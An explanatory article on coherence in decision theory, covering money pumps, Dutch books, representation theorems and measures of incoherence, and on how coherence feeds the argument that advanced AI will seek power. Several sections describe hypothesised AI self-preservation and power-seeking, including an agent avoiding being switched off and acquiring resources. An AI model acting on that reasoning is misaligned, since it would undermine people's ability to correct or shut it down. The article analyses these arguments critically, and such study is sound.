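# Measuring How Coherent AI Agents Are, and What Partial Coherence Means for Instrumental Convergence

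## Coherence, exploitation and the argument that AI will seek power

In decision theory and the philosophy of probability, coherence is consistency among an agent's own beliefs and preferences. An agent is anything that holds beliefs and makes choices, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. Its beliefs are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, and its preferences are coherent if they obey the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Coherence doesn't require the beliefs to be true or the preferences to be decent.

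Coherence entered the debate about dangerous AI through the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm unless they were designed very carefully. He argued that advanced systems will remove the inconsistencies in their beliefs and preferences. They will then act as though maximising some quantity, and will seek resources and continued operation as means to it, almost whatever that quantity is. The argument is simplest for fully consistent agents, but none exist, so its relevance to real systems depends largely on whether it also holds for agents that are only partly consistent.

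### Beliefs, preferences and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. A forecaster with credence 0.6 in rain thinks rain somewhat more likely than not. Credences are coherent when none is below 0, logical truths get exactly 1, and the credence that one of two events that can't both happen will occur equals the sum of the credences in each.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) says that an agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. Many economists mean only that the agent is disposed to pick A when both are available. The difference matters when the agent is a machine, because it is easy to record what a machine picks but hard to establish that it judges anything.

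A lottery is an option whose outcomes come with known probabilities, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. Each outcome has a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. The lottery's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it means a dry but encumbered walk in any weather, with utility 5. Leaving it at home means a soaking if it rains (utility 0) and a dry, unburdened walk if it does not (utility 10). Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximiser of expected utility takes the umbrella. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and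 8, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough; we also need the distances between them. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring these distances using preferences between lotteries. Suppose an agent likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We offer it a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and adjust the odds until it is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 0.75. The numbers given to the end points are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

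The method gives consistent numbers only if the agent's preferences between lotteries hang together. Four axioms state what that takes:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
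- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers any lottery with A as a prize to the same lottery with B in A's place.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given, whereas Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both a utility function and a coherent set of credences from preferences alone, provided those preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms.

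These theorems concern how one can describe an agent. The agent does not have to store a utility function or calculate expected utilities; its preferences only have to match those of an agent that does. Other descriptions may fit equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can also represent the same agent as having incoherent credences and failing to maximise expected utility.

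### How inconsistency can cost an agent

The usual reason to expect a capable agent to satisfy the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose money. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in each case strongly enough to pay 1 unit of money for the swap. It starts with A and 100 units, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer, at a price of 1 unit | Reason to accept | Agent then holds | Money left |
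|---|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | prefers C to A | C | 99 |
| B in exchange for C | prefers B to C | B | 98 |
| A in exchange for B | prefers A to B | A | 97 |

After three trades that it welcomed, the agent has what it started with but is 3 units poorer. This is a money pump, a sequence of trades that are each acceptable by the agent's own preferences but together are certain to leave it worse off. The trader can then repeat the same trades.

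Such a cycle need not come from muddle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar whenever the taste is the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes the sweeter cup. So one lump beats two, two beats three, and three beats one. Nor does much hang on the price. If the drinker prefers one cup to another at all, Gustafsson reasons, it must be by some margin, so some payment is small enough to be worth making. (A drinker who sees all three offers coming can stop after the first swap, though Gustafsson constructs other sequences that work against agents with foresight.)

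The counterpart of the money pump for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own credences but together lose whatever happens. Someone who gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on heads and 70 cents for one that returns $1 on tails, and so lose 30 cents either way. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called credences "coherent" if they are safe from Dutch books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out two theorems that make this definition agree with the one in terms of probability laws. Credences that break the laws are always open to a Dutch book, and those that obey them never are, given suitable limits on which bets count.

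### The chain from coherence to power

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk from March 2008, ran through the whole argument with a chess-playing robot as the example. Laid out in full, it has five steps:

1. A capable agent avoids sure losses.
2. An agent that avoids sure losses acts as though it were maximising expected utility.
3. An agent that acts in this way has goals.
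4. An agent with goals, almost whatever they are, would find power useful for reaching them. Power here includes resources, survival and freedom from interference.
5. The agent therefore pursues power.

Omohundro bases his case for the opening step on competitive pressure. In a market, rivals have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and take its money, and in biology, competing species do something similar. Both pressures act only on weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite its own code could look for every weakness it has, and it would have a reason to repair them all if the repairs required few enough resources. The argument depends heavily on that condition. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a review page by the researcher Katja Grace, accepts that some such "coherence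 pressure" exists but leaves open how strong it is, and allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

The argument that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses combines the money pumps with the representation theorems. If an agent that breaks an axiom is open to a sure loss, then an agent that is never open to one must satisfy the axioms, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's result it ranks lotteries by expected utility. Yudkowsky (2017) gave an influential version for readers in AI safety in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argued that an observer can view an agent as having consistent utilities if it is not following a dominated strategy, meaning one that some other available strategy strictly beats. The representation theorems are proved mathematics, but the money pumps rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, which Thornley disputes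 in *There are no coherence theorems*. Even Gustafsson, who defends money pumps, finds full ones only for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something that falls just short for continuity.

To say that an agent has goals is to say more than that it maximises expected utility. A utility function can rank anything, including entire histories of the agent's own movements, so any behaviour fits some utility function.

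The argument moves from goals to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful and would tend to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He identified certain instrumental values and held that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

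Survival is the clearest case. An agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, cannot play chess once someone switches it off. An agent also has a reason to preserve its present goals, because it is more likely to serve them later if it still has them. Resources such as energy, matter and time help with almost any goal.

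*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's sentence combines. The first is that certain things would help to realise a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The second claim is harder to establish, since agents can have several goals at once and may decline a useful means because it would set back their other goals. To argue that AI will disempower humanity, one must also show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

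Bostrom's own argument does not rely on the axioms. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and allowed that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains. This suggests that the later steps of the argument could hold without the earlier ones. However, Thorstad observes that many arguments that agents will pursue what is useful to them assume that those agents optimise their goals, often in something like the expected-utility sense. It is therefore unclear from its defenders' presentations how much coherence the argument needs.

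### Agents that are only partly coherent

Under the theorems, an agent is coherent only if it satisfies every axiom exactly, over every option or proposition in the domain. A single violation makes it incoherent, and every real system has at least one.

Agents fall short of perfect coherence partly for computational reasons. Coherent credences assign probability 1 to every logical truth, and no general procedure can decide whether a sentence is a logical truth. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events built from stock-market data, then calculated the largest profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the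 context could increase tenfold.

People also fail a yes-or-no test of coherence, as a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows. In one version, the prize depends on a draw from 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice removes the $2,400 on those 66 tickets from both options, leaving $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now switch to the larger prize. This violates the independence axiom, because the only change was to a part that both options shared, and no utility function over the money prizes fits both choices. The test therefore groups these people with an agent that chooses by rolling dice, even though they are predictable, can explain themselves and plainly want money.

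In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel raises the same complaint about beliefs. The standard theory separates credences that obey the laws of probability perfectly from those that do not, but it does not distinguish among the incoherent ones. Staffel argues that without some measure of distance from the ideal, it is hard to explain how human beings could approximate it.

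The representation theorems are exact, which is a problem for the argument about AI. Once an axiom fails, no utility function represents all of the agent's preferences. One might still represent nearly all of them, and the agent might then behave nearly like a maximiser, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees neither. Yudkowsky defends the idealisation by arguing that if a machine is much more capable than its human observers, they will be unable to spot its remaining mistakes, so it will look coherent to them. This may be right for some future system, but showing it requires evidence about how large and how visible the inconsistencies are, which the theorems cannot provide.

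This raises two questions, the first of which is how to measure the shortfall. The raw loss from a money pump or a Dutch book grows with the size and number of the transactions, so it is unsuitable as a measure. Doubling every bet in a Dutch book doubles the loss, and over ten rounds of the trades in the table the agent would lose 30 units instead of 3. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) corrects for this in the case of beliefs by dividing the sure loss by the amount that the parties put at risk.

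How partial coherence affects the argument that AI will seek power depends on the kind of incoherence. An agent that wavers over the best route to a fixed goal is incoherent, and so is an agent whose goal changes from one hour to the next. Money, time or not being switched off would be useful to the first agent whichever route it took. It is much less obvious that the second agent would find anything worth accumulating, or that it would keep at the task long enough to accumulate much.

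## What money-pump arguments show about imperfect agents

The argument that AI will seek power works only if every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is vulnerable to some sure loss, and if the prospect of loss makes capable agents consistent. Philosophers have raised serious objections to both claims.

### What the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and found none showing that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow a dominated strategy. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not concern trades or losses. The Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain only credences, so an agent with perfectly coherent credences can still have preferences that violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

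Yudkowsky named two other results as the serious mathematics behind the claim. Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the structure of probabilities, but it too places no constraints on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closer to supporting the claim. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. A policy avoids being strictly dominated by any other if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it cannot show that they must be.

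The case for coherence therefore has to rest on the money-pump arguments. Several commenters on Thornley's post called its title overblown, since the cited theorems exist and plainly bear on coherence. One added that a very powerful AI might satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one trivial matter that never comes up, and nobody would have reason to care. The commenter is right that a failure of representation can matter very little, but this doesn't answer Thornley's claim that some agents break the axioms, perhaps extensively, and are still safe from exploitation in principle.

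### How an agent with incomplete preferences avoids the pump

These agents violate completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, and we can distinguish them by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this second condition a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. An agent with a gap can still choose when it has to, perhaps by tossing a coin, so an agent that always chooses something may still have incomplete preferences.

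The money pump for completeness is meant to exploit the coin toss. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album.

| Stage | Agent that settles each gap arbitrarily | Agent that remembers what it turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | holds the egg and $1 | holds the egg and $1 |
| Offer of the album for the egg and $1 | may accept, and then holds the album | may accept, and then holds the album |
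| Offer of the egg for the album | may accept, and then holds the egg alone | refuses, and keeps the album |

The first agent can end up with only the egg, even though it could have kept the egg and the dollar, which it prefers. The second agent follows the rule of never taking anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the egg and a dollar, so it won't take the egg alone. Keeping the album violates none of its preferences, because it has no preference between the album and the egg.

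Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can predict what it would do later and plan accordingly. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between B and C. Because it foresaw that choice, it cannot prefer A to both B and C. Now suppose the rule forbids B because the agent prefers A to B. Following the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C, so it would not have passed up A.

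Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump in which the agent's incomplete preferences compel each losing step. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on what it passed up earlier. This is defensible as a principle of rationality but much less secure as a prediction about machines, because a machine with a memory can take into account the options it has already turned down, and it has a good reason to.

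An agent that trades only for things it strictly prefers also escapes the pump in the table, but it misses improvements. If it held the egg, it would refuse to trade it for the album, even if it could then trade the album for the egg and a dollar. A reader pointed out that Thornley's own rule had a problem with gambles. An agent might turn down a safe option for a better gamble, have bad luck, and then refuse a slightly worse version of the safe option even though it would now be an improvement. Thornley therefore limited the rule to cases in which the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option. In the same discussion, Thornley also became less confident that one should assume an AI knows its future trades. An agent that doesn't know them may end up with something worse than it could have had, but so may an agent with complete preferences that gives up a good option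 because it wrongly expects a better one.

A different worry is that the rule gradually makes the agent look complete. Once it has chosen the egg over the album, it will also refuse an album with a torn page, as though it preferred the egg to that. With every choice the agent's history settles more pairs. A reply under the post concedes that a sufficiently varied history would settle them all, but adds that this might take a very long time or never happen. After choosing the egg, for example, the agent can still have a gap between the egg and a slightly improved album. Such an agent is incoherent in the sense of the axioms for as long as any gaps remain, and it loses nothing by it. (Some researchers would build gaps of this sort into AI systems deliberately, as a safety measure.)

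### Why an exploitable agent may never pay for it

Even if every axiom had a working pump behind it, this would not establish that AI systems will obey the axioms. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument with three premises:

- For each axiom, an agent that violates it is open to a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as humans across cognitive tasks, will not be exploitable in this way.
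- Knowing that such a system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps people to predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The first fails at the continuity axiom. The nearest thing to a money pump for that axiom involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some outcome, a 1 per cent risk, or any smaller risk. That is peculiar, but each payment reduces the agent's risk, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model behaviour, though the paper doesn't develop the point.

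The argument for the second premise is that people will work hard to make these systems competent, keep the most capable ones and use AI to improve them further. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should remove the weakness. Bales thinks it will reduce the weakness but not eliminate it, and compares these systems to company boards. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Its preferences form a cycle even though each member's are consistent. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite harsh competition between companies, so either the cycles rarely harm them or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

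More intelligent agents also may not violate the axioms less. Bales cites evidence that many non-human animals come close to satisfying the axioms while humans violate them in various ways. A more intelligent agent may draw finer distinctions and form more preferences, which creates more opportunities for inconsistency.

The main weakness of the second premise is that it confuses being unexploitable with being unexploited. An agent is unexploitable if no possible sequence of trades would pump it, and unexploited if nobody actually pumps it. To avoid losing money, an agent only needs to be unexploited, which is far easier to achieve. For an agent to lose money because it has cyclic preferences over a rare mineral, somebody has to know about the cycle, want to profit from it and have some of the mineral to trade. Satisfying the axioms is also poor protection against a determined adversary,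 because swindlers can use false information, and states and employers can use threats or superior bargaining power, all of which work on agents with perfectly coherent preferences.

Some benefit remains because, as Bales notes, an agent can lose without an adversary if events happen to present the wrong choices in the wrong order. That gives the agent a reason to deal with the preference cycles it is likely to meet, but the representation theorems require it to have none.

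### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The third premise fails most completely. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent's preferences need not be cyclic, even though the trades look that way. It might prefer having a banana at the first moment to having an apple then, a carrot at the second moment to a banana then, and an apple at the third moment to a carrot then. These are six different outcomes, and this pattern of preferences among them violates no axiom.

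Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that covers every possible agent. Take any policy whatever, and let *h* stand for the whole history of the world up to some moment and *a* for an action. Define a utility function as follows:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows this policy earns 1 at every step, and any agent that departs from it earns less. The policy therefore maximises *U*, and the same construction works for any policy. A robot that only twitches maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, and an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A" also maximises some utility function. Neither pursues a goal in the ordinary sense, and there is no particular way to exploit either.

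The recipe makes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem empty only when the outcomes are histories. Most of the axioms concern lotteries. If an observer knows which history each action leads to, no lotteries remain and the axioms reduce to transitivity. The observer can always satisfy transitivity by ranking the history that the agent chose above those it didn't. If the outcomes are instead snapshots of the world at a given time, the theorem has real content. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would be about snapshots, and points out that utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything people care about. For instance, whether someone kept a promise depends on what happened earlier.

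Shah fully accepts the objection that nobody would build an intelligent machine to twitch. But this is a fact about what people want from their machines, so an argument that uses it no longer relies on consistency alone. The concession that an AI with an explicit utility function written into it would probably pursue goals also depends on knowing something about how people make the system, because a function that someone can write down is likely to be fairly simple.

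### Fixing the outcomes before measuring

Shah's recipe creates a practical problem for measuring incoherence. The earlier agent paid 1 unit each to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. If an outcome consists of the thing it holds and the money it has left, it lost 3 units for nothing. If each outcome also includes the time, it spent 3 units on things it wanted when it got them. If it enjoys trading, the trades may have been worth 3 units to it. The record of trades is the same in all three cases, so an agent's degree of incoherence is defined only relative to a specified list of outcomes.

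Predictions about an agent's behaviour also depend on what its preferences are over. A reply to critics of *There are no coherence theorems* describes an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent could notice its mistake and stop if its preferences are over flavours, but if they are over sequences of trades, it has made no mistake.

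A list of outcomes that is too fine makes every agent perfectly coherent, even the twitching robot, while one that is too coarse makes sensible agents look foolish. For example, if the only outcomes are cities, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has been money-pumped, even though the traveller wanted only to visit. Bales concludes that the utility functions we attribute to an AI need constraints based on real knowledge about AI, such as how current training methods shape systems or whether successful agents tend towards simple goals. The agent's credences need constraints too, because almost anything can look like a sensible way to pursue a given end if we can choose the agent's beliefs freely. Needing these constraints removes much of the argument's original appeal, which was the promise of predictions about future machines from almost no assumptions.

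Preferential gaps complicate measurement even after the list is fixed. Suppose an experimenter offers an agent the egg and the album many times, sees it choose each about half the time, and records indifference. The same happens with the album and the egg plus a dollar. But the agent chooses the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg every time. Indifference in the first two pairs would imply indifference in the third, so the experimenter will report a violation of transitivity. The agent actually has a gap in its preferences, and it loses nothing from the gap if it follows Thornley's rule. A count of broken axioms can thus be high for an agent whose losses are zero, so experimenters have to specify which of the two they want to measure.

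### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks he addresses the wrong question. Forecasting depends on which agents are likely to appear, and the twitching robot is a very unlikely one. Coherence is compatible with any behaviour, so it rules none out, but it could still make some kinds of behaviour much more common than others.

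Her second point is that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can explain its behaviour as coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, a dollar more than at the start, and can't go to the morning classes. A utility function that rewards agreeing to things would fit this behaviour. But suppose the program is actually acting on preferences for the user to have a membership, to have a better one and to have money, and weighs these differently from one offer to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even if an outsider can explain its behaviour as coherent.

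Grace describes three ways such reasons could affect real systems. An agent might revise its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it might favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She expects the revisions to be modest. An agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of purchases. It will then waste less, and waste keeps an inconsistent agent from achieving its goals. For example, a company that cycles through three chief executives with different strategies spends much of its effort undoing its own work. Grace therefore tentatively concludes that greater coherence usually makes behaviour more goal-directed.

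Grace's argument is a good reply to anyone who reads Shah's result as a reason to ignore coherence altogether. But it requires preferences that exist inside the agent and are distinct from its behaviour, and she admits that it isn't clear when something inside a machine counts as a preference. She suggests testing whether it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which brings back the question of which outcomes to look at. The requirement also means that the pressure applies only to systems that already have something like preferences.

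In a note, Grace raises but sets aside a deeper doubt about whether a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will buy an apple for $2, sell it for $1, and be a dollar poorer. Its preference for more money seems to give it a reason to stop, but it considered each swap even, which implies that having a dollar less is just as good. By repeating the swaps in one direction or the other, it can get from any sum of money to any other without making a trade it minds. Its preference for more money conflicts with its indifference to the swaps, and nothing in its inconsistent preferences determines which should give way. The agent could find as much support in them for becoming less coherent as for becoming more so.

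AI Impacts therefore lists a separate condition, that the possibility of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent. The agent could instead infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that were each good. Grace guesses that incoherent creatures often do want to reform in practice. The doubt applies mainly to agents that reform themselves, though. It doesn't arise when a developer is paying for the apples, or when a training process scores the agent on the money it has at the end, because something outside the agent then determines which of its comparisons counts.

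### What sets the strength of the pressure

Grace observes that the pressure toward coherence hasn't been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that people still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem. Computers may be easier to alter than brains, so this is weak evidence about machines. The strength of the pressure depends roughly on how much an agent loses through an inconsistency. Let *n* be the number of times a year that the agent could lose something through it, *q* the fraction of those times that it does, and *L* the average loss when it does. The agent then loses *n* × *q* × *L* a year, and the inconsistency is worth repairing only if the repair costs less than it saves.

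Suppose a purchasing program makes 10,000 purchases a year, and one in a thousand of them completes a losing cycle that costs 2 cents. The flaw costs 20 cents a year, and no company would retrain a model to remove it. If a supplier discovers the cycle and can trigger it once a second, the same flaw costs $1,728 a day. The preferences are equally incoherent in both cases, but the losses are larger in the second because the supplier is exploiting them.

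Repairing an agent's incoherent preferences has drawbacks and may not be possible. It takes effort that Bales thinks might protect the agent more if spent on, say, understanding financial markets. An agent usually can't compute an exact maximum, though it may be able to approximate one. Bales also describes a problem that arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences, and it might prefer A to C. It would then pay to swap C for A, which would leave it worse off by its designer's preferences. The AI Impacts page adds that an agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it is a logical relation among a great many preferences, and must be in a position to change those preferences.

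An agent can often stop the losses without becoming any more coherent. Thornley's rule does this for incomplete preferences. A commenter on the same post points out that even an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid every pump by refusing whichever trade would complete one. Refusing may mean passing up things it wants, but so would giving up some of its preferences, and refusing may sacrifice less. Competition and training therefore select directly against losses, and against incoherence only where it causes losses that the agent can't avoid with a smaller sacrifice.

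Such pressure would act unevenly. Bales suggests that advanced systems may behave like expected utility maximisers mainly in the situations they are most likely to encounter, or where exploitation is a serious risk. He also suggests that systems made with current methods may do so mainly in situations that resemble their training. Grace thinks that competition probably pushes agents towards valuing consistently the resources they need to survive. An agent shaped this way might handle money, energy and computing time quite consistently, because it deals with them constantly and rivals would exploit its mistakes, while its preferences about what to use them for remained inconsistent.

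## Measures of incoherence in beliefs

An agent's preferences are coherent or incoherent only relative to a list of outcomes, and choosing that list is the hard part. Coherence is easier to judge for beliefs. Once an observer has listed some events and worked out how they are logically related, the laws of probability determine which credences over them are coherent. The observer then has to measure how incoherent the agent's credences are. Statisticians and philosophers have used the amount of money an opponent could be certain of winning from the agent. Computer scientists who work on stores of uncertain information have used the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. The most convenient measures of each kind turn out to be the same.

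Most of what follows uses the example of an agent that has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and credence 0.2 that it will land tails. One of the two is certain to happen, so coherent credences would add up to 1.

### Sure-loss rates

An agent with credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails regards 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and likewise for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. It will buy or sell either ticket at that price. If an opponent buys one of each, the agent collects 40 cents and pays out $1 however the coin lands, so it loses 60 cents.

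The loss grows with the size of the bets, so it has to be divided by some measure of how much the parties risk. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) treats each bet as a pot to which both sides contribute. For each $1 ticket on the coin, the opponent puts in 20 cents, the agent puts in 80 cents, and the winner takes the dollar. This gives several possible divisors.

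| Divisor | Amount | Sure loss of $0.60 divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's contributions | $1.60 | 0.375 |
| The opponent's contributions | $0.40 | 1.5 |
| The sum of the stakes (both contributions together) | $2.00 | 0.3 |
| The largest single stake | $1.00 | 0.6 |

In each case, the agent's sure-loss rate is the highest ratio an opponent can achieve by choosing the bets and their sizes.

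The divisor affects which bets the opponent should choose. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. One agent has credence 0.5 in each candidate, and another has credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets add up to 1.5, and both agents have a rate of 1/3 when the divisor is the agent's contributions. When the divisor is the opponent's contributions, the first agent's rate is still 1/3, but the second's is 3/7. The opponent gets 3/7 by selling the second agent tickets on only the first two candidates, which gains 30 cents on contributions of 70 cents. Selling all three tickets would gain 50 cents, but on contributions of $1.50.

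Dividing an agent's guaranteed loss by the sum of the stakes can rank two agents in the opposite order from dividing it by the largest stake. Suppose one agent has credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails for each of ten coins. Another has credences of 0.65 and 0.65 for one coin and coherent credences about the other nine. With $1 tickets, the first agent loses 20 cents on stakes of $2 for each coin. Its rate by the sum of the stakes is 0.1 whether the opponent bets on one coin or all ten, because the loss and the stakes grow in proportion. The second agent loses 30 cents on stakes of $2, a rate of 0.15, so it is more incoherent by this measure. By the largest stake, which is $1, the first agent is more incoherent, because it loses $2 across the ten coins, a rate of 2, while the second agent's rate is 0.3.

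Dividing by the sum of the stakes therefore measures only the worst inconsistency, whereas dividing by the largest stake lets inconsistencies in different places add up. Staffel favours limiting each bet to a stake of 1, which amounts to dividing by the largest stake. That seems right for judging an agent's beliefs as a whole, but the result tends to grow with the number of questions, which makes it awkward for comparing agents that answered different numbers of them.

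### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

The second family of measures uses distances instead of bets. We can plot the agent's credences as a point, with one coordinate for each event. For the coin, the coherent points form a straight line from (1, 0), certainty of heads, to (0, 1), certainty of tails. The agent is at (0.2, 0.2), and its degree of incoherence is its distance from the line. According to Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* considers four ways of measuring that distance. In the table, *c* is the agent's credence in an event and *q* is the coherent credence we compare it with. The third row gives the square of the ordinary straight-line distance because the square is easier to work with.

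| Distance | Formula | Value at (0.2, 0.2) | Nearest coherent credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | sum of \|*q* − *c*\| | 0.6 | anything from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2) |
| Largest-coordinate | largest \|*q* − *c*\| | 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Squared | sum of (*q* − *c*)² | 0.18 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Kullback–Leibler | sum of *q* ln(*q*/*c*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *c*)) | 0.446 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The absolute distance doesn't identify which coherent credences to compare the agent with. Raising the credence in tails by 0.6 gives the same distance as raising both credences by 0.3. Squared and Kullback–Leibler distances always give a single nearest coherent point, provided some coherent point lies at a finite distance. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) proves this for a wider class of measures.

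The Kullback–Leibler distance gives more weight than the squared distance to incoherence in credences near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.4 in an event and its negation sum to 0.9 instead of 1, as do credences of 0.05 and 0.85. The squared distance from coherence is 0.005 for both pairs, but the Kullback–Leibler distance is about 0.010 for the first and 0.030 for the second. The Kullback–Leibler distance is infinite for an agent that gives both sides of the coin credence 0.

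It is hard to replace distance measures with a count of faulty credences, because it can be unclear which credences are faulty. De Bona's *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* gives a medical example in which three specialists describe patients with a certain disease. The first says that at least 60 per cent have both symptoms S1 and S2, the second that at least 50 per cent have S1 without S2, and the third that at most 80 per cent have S1. The first two claims conflict, because together they imply that at least 110 per cent have S1. The third is consistent with either of the others alone, so it seems not to be part of the problem. But if the first figure is lowered to 50 per cent to resolve the conflict, the first two claims imply that every patient has S1, which contradicts the third.

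De Bona uses cases like this to show that three attractive requirements on a measure can't all hold:

- The measure is zero only for consistent statements.
- Removing a statement that belongs to no minimal conflict leaves the measure unchanged.
- Small changes in the numbers make only small changes in the measure.

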